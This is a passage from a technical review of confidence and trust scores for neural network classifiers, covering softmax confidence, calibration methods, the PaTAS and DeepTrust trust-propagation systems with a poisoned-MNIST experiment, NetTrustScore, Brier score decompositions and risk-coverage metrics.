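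The learned weights fit this interpretation. On Landsat, the second network gave little weight to the classifier's own probability for the classes where it gave heavy weight to neighbours, with a correlation of −0.90 between the two sets of weights. On the Adult data set, the classifier's probabilities alone did better than the neighbours alone.

The second network also produces a probability for every class, so it is a classifier too and could replace the first network's answer instead of just rating it. Xiong and colleagues do not separate how well the combination warns of wrong predictions from how much it improves classification.

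### Plain confidence in a wider benchmark

The benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues covers many more kinds of score and of failure. It uses six image collections and tests the classifiers on four kinds of image:

- ordinary test images;
- new subtypes of familiar classes, or familiar classes from new places;
- images with added blur, noise or other damage;
- images of classes that were absent from training.

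They ranked the scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve. This area is the error rate among the cases the model answers itself, averaged over all levels of coverage, so it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score.

The main finding is that no published alternative beat softmax confidence across this range of conditions. Softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities that a network computes in its last step, and the finding covers two versions of it. With convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, the plain version placed between third and ninth of twelve scores on ordinary test images. The other version, Monte Carlo dropout, averages the probabilities from 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. It placed between first and fourth. Some of its advantage came from higher accuracy on several of the image collections,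 but its AUROC was also slightly higher than plain softmax's on all six.

Some alternatives did much better than plain softmax confidence on particular datasets. ConfidNet, which adds a trained component to estimate the probability of the correct class, had an AUROC of 0.956 on tissue images from familiar hospitals, compared with 0.892 for softmax, with the same classifier accuracy. But on wildlife camera photographs, ConfidNet scored 0.708 and softmax 0.891, so choosing ConfidNet because of its tissue results would have been a mistake there.

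Jaeger and colleagues did not test Jiang's trust score. The most similar score in their benchmark is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction. They applied it to the internal representations of a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. On ordinary test images, it ranked last of nine scores on five of the six image collections and seventh on the other. On images of new classes, it ranked first in seven of eleven tests.

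For the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence was better than Mahalanobis distance at separating correct from wrong answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.949 versus 0.904). Distance was slightly better when the task was to separate correct answers on CIFAR-10 images from images of CIFAR-100 classes (0.982 versus 0.972). The results suggest that distance is more useful for noticing unfamiliar classes than for finding ordinary mistakes. They don't show how Jiang's ratio would have done, because it compares two distances and the Mahalanobis score uses only one.

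Jaeger and colleagues also found that a common implementation makes softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits. When a network is very confident, its largest probability may be so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. Many cases then tie at the top and can't be ranked against each other. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the rounding error rate was 82% with 32 bits, and the AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.949 with 64 bits. The predictions and their accuracy were the same.

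A trust score could therefore beat the model's confidence just because the confidence was rounded. The gap of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 is larger than most of the differences between confidence and trust scores in the table above. Rounding had only a marginal effect on the convolutional networks, so it doesn't necessarily explain earlier results. But anyone who compares a new score with the confidence of a highly accurate network should first compute that confidence with 64 bits, or apply temperature scaling before the conversion to probabilities, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend.

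### Better calibration, worse warnings

If raw confidence is often too high, calibrating it seems an obvious way to improve it as a warning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested this with three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared ordinary training with four training methods that improve calibration:

- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels.
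- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the right class with something lower.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.
- The Lp norm method penalizes large raw outputs.

They also tested methods for detecting unfamiliar classes, such as ODIN and the energy score. The table shows the AUROC for finding wrong predictions on familiar classes with ResNet110, one of the networks.

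| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Mixup | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Label smoothing | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.846 |
| Lp norm | 0.882 | 0.821 |
| Energy score | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ODIN | 0.795 | 0.690 |

Across all three networks and both data sets, calibration methods had a lower AUROC than ordinary training in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was focal loss with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. The drops in AUROC ranged from almost nothing to about 0.10, and were largest for label smoothing on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues found the same general pattern with two networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images.

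The methods worked as their designers intended. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the expected calibration error from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.846, so confidence matched accuracy much better without being any better at identifying errors. A lower AUROC is not always a reason to reject a method, however. Mixup raised the same network's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.4%, and the network's average error rate over all levels of coverage fell slightly because it made fewer errors overall.

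Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting a model's expected loss into three parts. The calibration loss comes from confidence that doesn't match the observed frequencies. The grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to cases whose true probabilities differ. The rest comes from uncertainty that no model could remove.

A model might give two predictions the same confidence of 0.8 when their true chances of being right are 0.6 and 1.0. Those chances average 0.8, so the calibration loss is zero, but the grouping loss, measured with squared error, is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. Calibration methods that lower confidence for all predictions can remove calibration loss but increase grouping loss. In experiments, the average confidence for correctly classified images fell noticeably during training with these methods, which brought it closer to the confidence for misclassified ones.

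Temperature scaling doesn't retrain the network, so it should do less harm. When Zhu and colleagues set the temperature on validation images, the AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.018 in all six combinations of network and data set. Even when they chose the best temperature using the test images, which isn't possible in practice, the AUROC rose by less than 0.003. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, temperature scaling raised the AUROC in four of nine cases and lowered it in five. So the consistent improvement in ranking that Galil and colleagues found on ImageNet doesn't extend to every data set. Temperature scaling may help most where rounding has created ties.

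Methods for detecting unfamiliar classes fail for a different reason, which Zhu and colleagues derive from the best possible rules for the two tasks. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and c for declining to answer. To avoid wrong predictions, a model should decline when the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it should answer only when that probability is at least 0.9. The rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the training data with how common it is in the outside data. The two rules can reject different inputs, because an input can be typical of the training data but hard to classify, or unusual but clearly on one side of the boundary between classes.

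For example, the training cases might lie on a line, with cats at −3 and dogs at 3. A case at 0.5 is familiar but ambiguous, so a classifier's confidence is low. A case at 20 is unlike anything in training, but a typical classifier is very confident that it is a dog because it is far on the dogs' side.

Unlike confidence or a pure measure of familiarity, Jiang's ratio is low for both the ambiguous case and the strange one. It is 3.5/2.5 = 1.4 for the ambiguous case at 0.5 and 23/17 = 1.35 for the strange case at 20, compared with 8/2 = 4 for an ordinary dog at 5. Flagging both kinds of case is useful if a person will review both anyway, though the ratio alone doesn't show which kind a case is. But if the strange cases are mostly dogs after all, the trust score will rank many correct answers among the likely errors, and the model's confidence will do better.

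## Can a trust score expose a fault while predictions are still correct?

Confidence and nearest-neighbour scores do not account for where the training labels came from, so a classifier trained partly on falsified labels can get high scores as long as its answers look normal. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Parallel Trust Assessment System to address this. The system runs alongside a neural network without changing its answers. It starts from a judgement of how reliable the training data are and carries that judgement through training and into each prediction.

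Ouattara and colleagues claim that PaTAS flags predictions that are correct but rely on parameters (the numbers a network learns) that came from corrupted data. Accuracy on those predictions can't reveal the fault. Their experiments show lower trust in these predictions, but in the main experiment the researchers told PaTAS which labels were false.

### Opinions with three parts

PaTAS uses subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning in which an opinion has three parts: trust, distrust and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. An opinion can come from counting evidence, with r observations in favour and s against:

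trust = r/(r + s + 2)
distrust = s/(r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

With no evidence, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With nine observations in favour and nine against, it is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, but the three-part opinion distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

When a step of the calculation needs a single number, PaTAS uses the projected probability, which is the trust plus a share of the uncertainty. Ouattara and colleagues set this share, called the base rate, to one half.

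### Passing trust through a network

Their example is a formula that estimates an apartment's rent as 10 times its size plus 100 times its number of rooms. It works like a single neuron with two inputs and two learned coefficients. Suppose both inputs are fully trusted, the opinion on the size coefficient is (0.8, 0, 0.2), and the opinion on the room coefficient is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

PaTAS first discounts each input by its coefficient. It multiplies the input's trust and distrust by the coefficient's projected probability and counts the remainder as uncertainty. It then fuses the results with an average that gives more weight to the more certain opinion:

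trust = (t₁u₂ + t₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)
uncertainty = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

Here t is the trust and u the uncertainty of each discounted opinion. Distrust follows the same rule as trust.

| | Size | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on the input | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Opinion on the coefficient | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
| Projected probability of the coefficient | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Discounted opinion | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) |

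The fused opinion on the rent has a trust of 0.84, a distrust of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.16. A plain average of 0.9 and 0.6 would give a trust of 0.75, so the less trusted coefficient has only a small effect. Its distrust of 0.2 has also become uncertainty. A fully trusted input never produces distrust in the output, however bad the coefficients are, so Ouattara and colleagues mostly report only the trust value.

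If the room count were fully distrusted instead, its discounted opinion would be (0, 0.6, 0.4) and the fused opinion would be (0.72, 0.12, 0.16). If both inputs were fully uncertain, the result would be (0, 0, 1). In this basic form, the sizes of the coefficients don't affect the result, so doubt about the room count would lower the trust by the same amount if each room added 1 to the rent instead of 100.

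In a full network, PaTAS repeats the calculation for every neuron, layer by layer, and ends with an opinion for each possible answer. For a single prediction, it can restrict the calculation to the active neurons, so the opinion reflects the input's path through the network.

### How training changes the trust in a parameter

Every parameter starts at (0, 0, 1). Training then proceeds in small batches of examples. For each batch, the training procedure computes a gradient for every parameter, which determines how strongly the batch's errors push that parameter to change. PaTAS updates its opinions after each batch as follows:

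1. For each neuron, count the incoming weights with a gradient below a threshold ε as evidence in favour, and the others as evidence against. Turn the counts into an opinion.
2. Adjust this opinion for the trust in the batch's labels, so that large gradients count for less when the labels are doubtful.
3. Fuse the result with the current opinion on each weight.
4. Take the lower of the two trust values for the weight's input and the batch's labels, and the higher of their two distrust values. Multiply the opinion on the weight by this combination.

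The reasoning behind step 1 is that a weight that still needs large corrections under trusted labels has not settled on a value that the data support. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient is only a proxy, since the learning rate and the random mix of examples in a batch also affect it.

In step 4, the supplied opinions have a large effect on trust. If the labels are fully distrusted, the combined opinion is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying by it sets the trust in every affected weight to zero, whatever the gradients were. If the labels are fully uncertain and the inputs are trusted, the multiplication rule with a base rate of one half cuts the trust to a third.

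Ouattara and colleagues also prove several theorems about PaTAS. For example, opinions converge if the evidence stops changing, and swapping trust and distrust in the input swaps them in the output. These theorems show that the arithmetic is consistent, which is all Ouattara and colleagues claim for them, but they don't show that low trust predicts any kind of failure.

### The poisoned digits

The main experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In a third of the training images, the researchers added a small patch to the top-left corner and swapped the labels of 6s and 9s. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on the full set. It classified ordinary digits well but misclassified nearly every 6 that had the patch.

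Ouattara and colleagues then compared clean 3s, which the tampering had not targeted, with clean 6s. Over ten trainings, the network classified 98.0% of the 3s and 97.6% of the 6s correctly, but the trust was 0.884 for 3s and 0.503 for 6s. Accuracy on patched 6s, however, was 1.0%, so accuracy exposes the fault even more clearly than trust does if evaluators know to test such images.

The researchers also varied the size of the patch. Accuracy on clean 3s and clean 6s stayed between 97% and 98% throughout.

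| Patch (pixels) | Trust, 3s | Trust, 6s | Accuracy, patched 3s | Accuracy, patched 6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.897 | 0.577 | 78.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.895 | 0.576 | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.881 | 0.570 | 22.1% | 0.8% |
| 27 × 27 | 0.697 | 0.490 | 0% | 0% |

A one-pixel patch is enough to lower the trust for 6s, but the trust for 3s hardly changes as the patch grows from one pixel to 100, even though accuracy on patched 3s drops from 78% to 22%. The trust values in the table assume a fully trusted image, so they describe the learned parameters and not the effect of the patch on a particular picture. Someone who took 0.88 to mean that the network classifies 3s reliably would miss the drop in accuracy on patched 3s.

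### How much of the gap did the researchers supply?

Ouattara and colleagues assigned distrust to the patch pixels and to the labels of the patched 6s and 9s, and trust to everything else. Step 4 of the update passes these opinions into the parameters. The formula should therefore give lower trust for 6s than for 3s, whether or not PaTAS detected anything in the network's behaviour.

Their experiment on breast tumours gives some idea of how strongly the supplied opinions affect the result. A small network classifies tumours as benign or malignant, using a data set of 569 samples with 30 measurements each. The researchers damaged the measurements or the labels and assigned opinions to match. The table gives results from single training runs with ε = 0.1.

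| Opinion on measurements | Opinion on labels | Trust | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 98% | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 96% | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 69% | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 66% | 85% |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.11 | 66% | 85% |
| Any | Distrusted | 0 | 96–98% | 3–4% |

The rows with a trust of 0.28 and 0.11 use the same damaged data and have the same accuracy. Ouattara and colleagues changed only the opinion they assigned to the data, and the trust fell by more than half. The two networks with trusted labels have similar test accuracies, 97% and 96%, but very different trust scores, 0.88 and 0.32. That difference reflects information the researchers had already entered when they declared the measurements uncertain.

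The row with distrusted labels is the most instructive. With two classes, replacing every label swaps benign and malignant throughout. The network learned the swapped labels almost perfectly, so it had high training accuracy but got nearly every test case wrong. A trust of zero is the right warning here, but step 4 gives that value as soon as someone declares the labels distrusted. Gradients alone would probably have given no warning, because a network that fits its labels well needs few large corrections.

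The same reasoning applies to the poisoned digits. The network's training accuracy was at least 96.4% for every patch size, so it had learned most of the false labels too. When Ouattara and colleagues varied ε from 0.05 to 1 on undamaged MNIST, with fully trusted data and the same network design, trust was 0.989 at every value they tried. This suggests that nearly all gradients were already below 0.05, the ε they used for the poisoned digits. If all 128 weights entering an output neuron count as evidence in favour, the counting formula gives a trust of 128/130, or 0.985, close to the reported 0.989. So most of the gap between 3s and 6s probably came from the supplied distrust rather than the gradients. Training on the same poisoned images with every label marked as trusted would measure the gradients' share directly.

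The threshold ε also affects the scale of the score. For the tumour network with fully trusted data, changing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the trust from 0.88 to 0.62, although ε does not affect the network's predictions. A trust of 0.62 therefore has no fixed meaning, and only comparisons between networks with the same settings make sense.

A practical objection is that anyone who can mark the patch pixels and the false labels already knows about the patch. They could put the patch on some test images and measure accuracy, or just count the distrusted labels in each class, which would also separate the 6s from the 3s.

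The supplied opinions would be more useful if someone doubted part of the data without knowing what was wrong with it. A hospital might learn that one of its annotators was poorly trained. PaTAS could then estimate which of the network's answers depend most on that person's labels, before anyone had designed a test for the resulting errors. The digit experiment partly supports this use, since distrust in certain labels lowered the trust for 6s far more than for 3s.

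In a separate paper, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) base the opinion about each example's label on annotators' votes rather than a researcher's prior knowledge. By the counting formula above, four votes for a label and one against would give (0.57, 0.14, 0.29). This approach would help with ambiguous examples and careless annotators. But if an attacker changed the labels after annotation, the votes would help detect the change only if someone compared them with the altered labels.

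### The audit of flipped labels

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether PaTAS can find a fault by itself. Ouattara and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random. They gave PaTAS an uninformative opinion on the labels, with no indication of which were wrong. PaTAS computes trust from the training run, so the calculation requires no test data.

With no flipped labels, accuracy on clean test images was 97.9% and trust was 0.998. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to 94.7% and trust to 0.682, relative drops of 3% and 32%. But the error rate rose from 2.1% to 5.3%, so anyone with a clean test set would notice the damage too. With 30% and 50% of the labels flipped, trust stayed about the same as with 10%. A low trust score could therefore indicate that something is wrong with the labels, but not how much.

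Even when the trust score is used only as an alarm, there is a simpler alternative, which is to run the trained network on its own training examples and count how often its answer differs from the given label. In the same audit, the rate of disagreement almost exactly matched the share of flipped labels. This works because a network that has learned the general pattern without memorizing every example will give the right answer where the label is wrong. The same effect appeared in the tumour data, where a network trained on noisy labels and clean measurements agreed with 69% of its training labels but was right on 94% of the clean test cases. Like the trust score, the disagreement rate can be calculated without test data, and it rises as the damage increases.

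Disagreement does not expose the fault when the false labels follow a rule that the network can learn, such as a complete swap of benign and malignant. The patched 6s and 9s are a similar case. Neither the count nor the gradients are likely to help with such faults, and a user would have to know something about where the data came from.

Another problem with the audit is that part of the drop in trust from 0.998 to 0.682 may reflect a different opinion on the labels and not anything that PaTAS detected in them. As described above, a fully uncertain opinion on the labels cuts the trust in each weight to a third in every update. Under that rule, the trust in an output can't exceed two thirds, even for a fully trusted input, so the run without flipped labels, which scored 0.998, presumably used trusted labels. A switch to an uncertain opinion in the flipped runs would also help to explain why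 the trust fell at once and then stayed flat. However, 0.682 is slightly above two thirds, so the opinions in those runs may not have been fully uncertain throughout. Using the same label opinion at every flip rate, including zero, would remove the doubt.

The audit also worked on a larger network. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had a trust of 0.521 with noisy labels and 0.697 with clean ones. The same question about the label opinions applies here.

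### DeepTrust, an earlier attempt

*There Is Hope After All* (Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan, 2020) applied subjective logic to neural networks before PaTAS did. Its system, DeepTrust, combines opinions on the data with evidence from training, like PaTAS. DeepTrust counts an output as evidence in favour if the output is close enough to the true label, so part of the score is a count of correct answers. It gives one opinion to a whole data point, and the researchers assume that whoever collected the data supplies that opinion.

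They tested two MNIST networks with 1,000 hidden neurons each, one with a single hidden layer and the other with the neurons divided between two layers. They altered a growing share of the training labels and gave the altered examples a fully uncertain opinion. In the table, trust is the projected probability.

| Altered labels | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, two layers | Trust, one layer | Trust, two layers |
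|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.5% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 60.7% | 44.7% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 50.0% | 30.3% |
| 50% | 52.6% | 53.2% | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 50.0% | 25.1% |

The trust score stops falling at 50% for one network and 25% for the other, while accuracy keeps dropping. Beyond that point, the score depends on how many layers the network has and no longer on the damage. Accuracy tracks the damage much better, but measuring it requires correct labels.

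Cheng and colleagues suggest using trust to choose between networks with similar accuracy, and would prefer the single-layer network here. To support that advice, they would need evidence that the network with higher trust fails less in some way that matters. In their own results, the two-layer network was more accurate at seven of the eleven levels of damage.

The trust score depends on the supplied opinions as much as it does in PaTAS. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained small networks to compute a simple logical function, using the same data but six different opinions about how much to trust it. The networks could learn the function very well, but the final trust ranged from very high when the data was fully trusted to very low when it was fully distrusted.

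They also applied DeepTrust to a network that used opinion polls to predict the 2016 US presidential election. DeepTrust gave a trust of only 0.21 to the prediction that Hillary Clinton would win and 0.5 to the prediction that Donald Trump would win. But the researchers used the actual election results to calculate these values, so the test doesn't show that DeepTrust could have flagged the Clinton prediction as unreliable before the vote.

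### Estimating trust in the inputs

Ouattara and colleagues went further than DeepTrust in one respect. For their last group of experiments, they estimated the opinions on the inputs from data. Their method compares each feature of a new input, such as the brightness of one pixel, with its usual range in training:

1. Compute the feature's mean and standard deviation in the clean training data. Set a minimum for the deviation, so that features that almost never vary don't produce extreme results.
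2. Let z be the new value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The conformity is 1 if z is at most 1, and exp(−(z − 1)²/2) if it is larger.
3. Give more weight to features that vary little, up to a limit.
4. Treat conformity as evidence in favour and its shortfall from 1 as evidence against. Add up the evidence over all features and turn it into an opinion.

The researchers used this method to test the patched digits again, this time without giving PaTAS the patch's location. Trust was 0.780 for clean images and 0.499 for patched ones, so PaTAS could distinguish the patched images without that information.

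The result is less surprising given that the patch was in an ideal place for detection. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so the corner pixels are almost always black. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a white pixel there differs from its mean by about 50 times the minimum deviation, and its conformity is essentially zero. A white pixel near the centre might lie only 1.5 deviations from its mean and have a conformity of 0.88. The method might therefore do much worse with a patch in the middle of the image.

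The test also doesn't show whether PaTAS can find the fault in the parameters. Ouattara and colleagues fed the estimated opinions into a network they had already trained, and they do not describe retraining the parameter trust without the supplied distrust. The experiment therefore supports the claim that PaTAS can detect a patched input without knowing the patch, but not that it can discover unaided that the network's correct answers on clean 6s rest on corrupted data. The flipped-label audit comes closest to testing whether it can, but that audit has the problems described above.

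To score a single prediction, the full system multiplies the trust in the path through the network by the trust in the input. The product P then pulls the model's confidence towards the value it would have by guessing:

score = P × confidence + (1 − P)/(number of classes)

With ten classes, a confidence of 0.99 and P = 0.5, the score is 0.495 + 0.05 = 0.545.

Ouattara and colleagues tested how well this score separates damaged images from clean ones, and familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They compared it with softmax confidence and with input conformity alone, which uses neither the network nor trust propagation. The table gives the AUROC for these tasks with convolutional networks. Fashion-MNIST is the set of clothing pictures.

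| Task | Full PaTAS score | Input conformity alone | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged MNIST images | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.662 |
| Damaged Fashion-MNIST images | 0.859 | 0.994 | 0.711 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.700 |
| Clothing, for a network trained on digits | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Digits, for a network trained on clothing | 0.201 | 0.481 | 0.281 |

The full PaTAS score beats softmax in four of the five tasks, but the conformity of the input alone does better than the full score in every task except damaged CIFAR-10 images, where the full score leads by 0.009. That lead may come from the confidence included in the full score rather than from the propagation of trust. Ouattara and colleagues attribute the detection of damaged and unfamiliar inputs to the conformity part.

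When the network trained on clothing was given digits, the full score did much worse than guessing because it usually rated the unfamiliar digits above the familiar garments. Digits have few bright pixels and activate few parts of the network, and the method gives such short paths higher trust scores. Ouattara and colleagues warn against using the score to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The conformity measure depends on images being aligned, so that each pixel has a predictable range. In GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, every pixel varies a lot, and the AUROC for damaged images was only 0.545. The researchers give a way to predict this from the training images before training any model. In MNIST, 40% of the pixels vary little enough to get at least four times the reference weight, compared with 18% in Fashion-MNIST and none in GTSRB.

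A score that detects damaged images can still be worse than softmax confidence at detecting wrong answers. On clean images, the full PaTAS score ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.986 for both on MNIST. On damaged images, its AUROC was 0.895, against 0.974 for softmax. This is probably because a network often reads a damaged digit correctly, so many correct answers receive low scores. On CIFAR-10, where the damage caused many errors, the two scores were nearly equal on a mix of clean and damaged images, at 0.798 for PaTAS and 0.807 for softmax.

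## How much of a trust score is accuracy in another form?

Researchers compute most whole-model trust scores from the answers a model got right and wrong, although PaTAS can score a network without any test results. Formulas based on those answers usually include accuracy, so a high score may mean little more than that the model makes few errors. Breaking down the formula shows how much of the score comes from accuracy.

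### NetTrustScore

Wong and colleagues base the NetTrustScore on two assumptions: we trust people less when they give a wrong answer confidently, and less when they give a right answer hesitantly. An answer with confidence C earns a credit of

C^α if it is right
(1 − C)^β if it is wrong

The exponents α and β control how fast the credit falls as confidence moves away from the ideal. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, which gives the basic form from the first section. If each kind of answer counts in proportion to its number of test cases, the average credit is

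NetTrustScore = a × C_right + (1 − a) × (1 − C_wrong)

where a is the accuracy on the test set, C_right is the mean confidence in right answers and C_wrong is the mean confidence in wrong ones.

For a model that is always fully confident, C_right and C_wrong are both 1, so the score equals the accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it gave every answer a confidence of 1, it would score 0.80. These figures are calculated from the definition and are not experimental results, but they show that a model can raise its score by becoming overconfident. For any single answer that is more likely to be right than wrong, the expected credit is also highest at a confidence of 1.

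Different exponents don't solve this. Wong and colleagues suggest a larger β for medical uses, to penalize overconfidence more heavily. But a wrong answer given with full confidence already scores zero, so a larger β only lowers the score of wrong answers given with some doubt. With β = 2, the calibrated model's score drops from 0.68 to 0.648, while the overconfident model's stays at 0.80. Lowering both exponents to 0.5 helps somewhat, but the score is then highest at a confidence of about 0.94, which is still too high.

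Wong and colleagues compared four image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Accuracy | NetTrustScore | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.713 | 0.839 | 0.515 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.723 | 0.839 | 0.502 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.739 | 0.845 | 0.493 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.776 | 0.887 | 0.565 |

The order by NetTrustScore is the order by accuracy, so anyone choosing among these networks would make the same choice with either number.

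ResNet-50 is 6.9 percentage points more accurate than MobileNet-V2, but its trust score is only 0.037 higher because accuracy has a limited effect on the score. With MobileNet-V2's averages, turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the credit for that answer from 0.507 to 0.845, so each percentage point of accuracy adds only about 0.0034 to the score. Wong and colleagues attribute the small gap to ResNet-50's greater overconfidence in its wrong answers, but their averages don't quite support this. That overconfidence lowered ResNet-50's score by about 0.018, while its higher confidence in right answers raised it by about 0.032, so the differences in confidence widened the gap overall.

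All four networks score above their accuracy, which a fully confident model can't do, so the NetTrustScore does contain some information about confidence. Subtracting accuracy from the score doesn't isolate that information, because a network that makes more errors has more chances to earn credit for low confidence when it is wrong. The differences are 0.068, 0.062, 0.052 and 0.020, and ranking the four networks by them exactly reverses their order.

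### The trust matrix

In *Where Does Trust Break Down?*, Hryniowski, Wang and Wong (2020) average the same credit separately for each combination of right answer and model's answer. They call the resulting table a trust matrix. The cells on its diagonal cover right answers, and every other cell covers one particular mistake. A low value off the diagonal means that the network makes that mistake confidently. ResNet-50 confidently confused street signs and switches, and MobileNet-V2 confidently confused table lamps and cellphones. Hryniowski and colleagues suggest collecting more training data for such pairs.

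They also give separate scores for right and wrong answers. ResNet-50 scores 0.887 on right answers and 0.435 on wrong ones, and MobileNet-V2 scores 0.845 and 0.507. These are the mean confidences from the table above, with the confidence in wrong answers subtracted from 1. Accuracy is no longer part of the formula, and MobileNet-V2, the less accurate network, has the better score on wrong answers. It also has the larger gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers, 0.352 against 0.322, so its errors may be slightly easier to spot.

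The trust matrix therefore adds information about the model's confidence, which accuracy and an ordinary confusion matrix leave out. But ResNet-50 made only about 610 errors across all the off-diagonal cells, so some of the averages probably come from very few photographs, which makes them uncertain.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is an older measure that avoids the NetTrustScore's fault. It is the mean squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The model with 80% accuracy gets 0.16 if it always states 0.8 and 0.20 if it always states 1.0, so honesty pays. (Jaeger and colleagues give a version that sums the squared differences over all the classes.)

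If we group the answers by confidence, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy a, so it is large when the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both averages weight each group by its share of the answers. The last term depends only on accuracy.

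The table applies this to classifiers A and B from the first section, which are both right 90% of the time, and to a new classifier C, which is right 99% of the time and gives 0.99 to every answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (squared) | 0.0325 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 |
| a(1 − a) | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0325 | 0.0900 | 0.0099 |

A, whose confidence identifies every error, has a better Brier score than B. C's confidence can't identify any of its errors, but C still has the best score of the three, solely because of its accuracy.

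Comparing only the resolutions would also be unfair, because resolution can't exceed a(1 − a). A classifier with 99% accuracy that separated its errors perfectly would have a resolution of 0.0099, about a ninth of A's. Comparing models of different accuracy would require dividing resolution by a(1 − a).

Jaeger and colleagues object to using the Brier score to evaluate how well a model chooses which cases to hand to a person, because the score mixes calibration with ranking and only ranking matters for that choice. The Brier score also requires probabilities, so it can't assess a distance-based score like that of Jiang and colleagues.

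### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Jaeger and colleagues used to rank scores in their benchmark, works with any score that orders cases. Researchers also use it for language models, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). Sort the N test cases from most to least confident, and let R_i be the error rate among the first i. Then

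AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)/N

A lower AURC is better. If a model's confidence is uninformative, ranking cases by confidence puts them in random order, so the expected error rate is the same at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this constant error rate as its random baseline. A model with 1% errors and uninformative confidence therefore has an AURC of about 0.010.

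By comparison, a model that is wrong 30% of the time but ranks every error below every right answer makes no errors at coverage up to 70%. At a higher coverage x, its error rate is (x − 0.7)/x. Its AURC, the average error rate over all levels of coverage, is 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.050. So the model with perfect ranking has an AURC five times as high as the model with no ranking.

This is fine if the aim is few errors, since the model with 1% errors makes fewer on average over the possible thresholds. But its low AURC isn't evidence that its confidence is useful.

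A common correction, the excess AURC, subtracts the AURC that the same model would have with perfect ranking. Jaeger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this removes the effect of the classifier's performance and leaves a pure measure of ranking. Traub and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, reject that view in a later paper. The table shows why, with a third model that has a 30% error rate and uninformative confidence. It also includes AUGRC, the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose.

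| | 1% errors, uninformative | 30% errors, perfect ranking | 30% errors, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| Excess AURC | 0.010 | 0 | 0.250 |
| AUGRC | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.150 |

Excess AURC correctly gives the perfect ranker the best value. The two models with uninformative confidence have equally useless rankings, but their scores are 0.010 and 0.250, entirely because their error rates differ.

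### Errors at the top of the ranking

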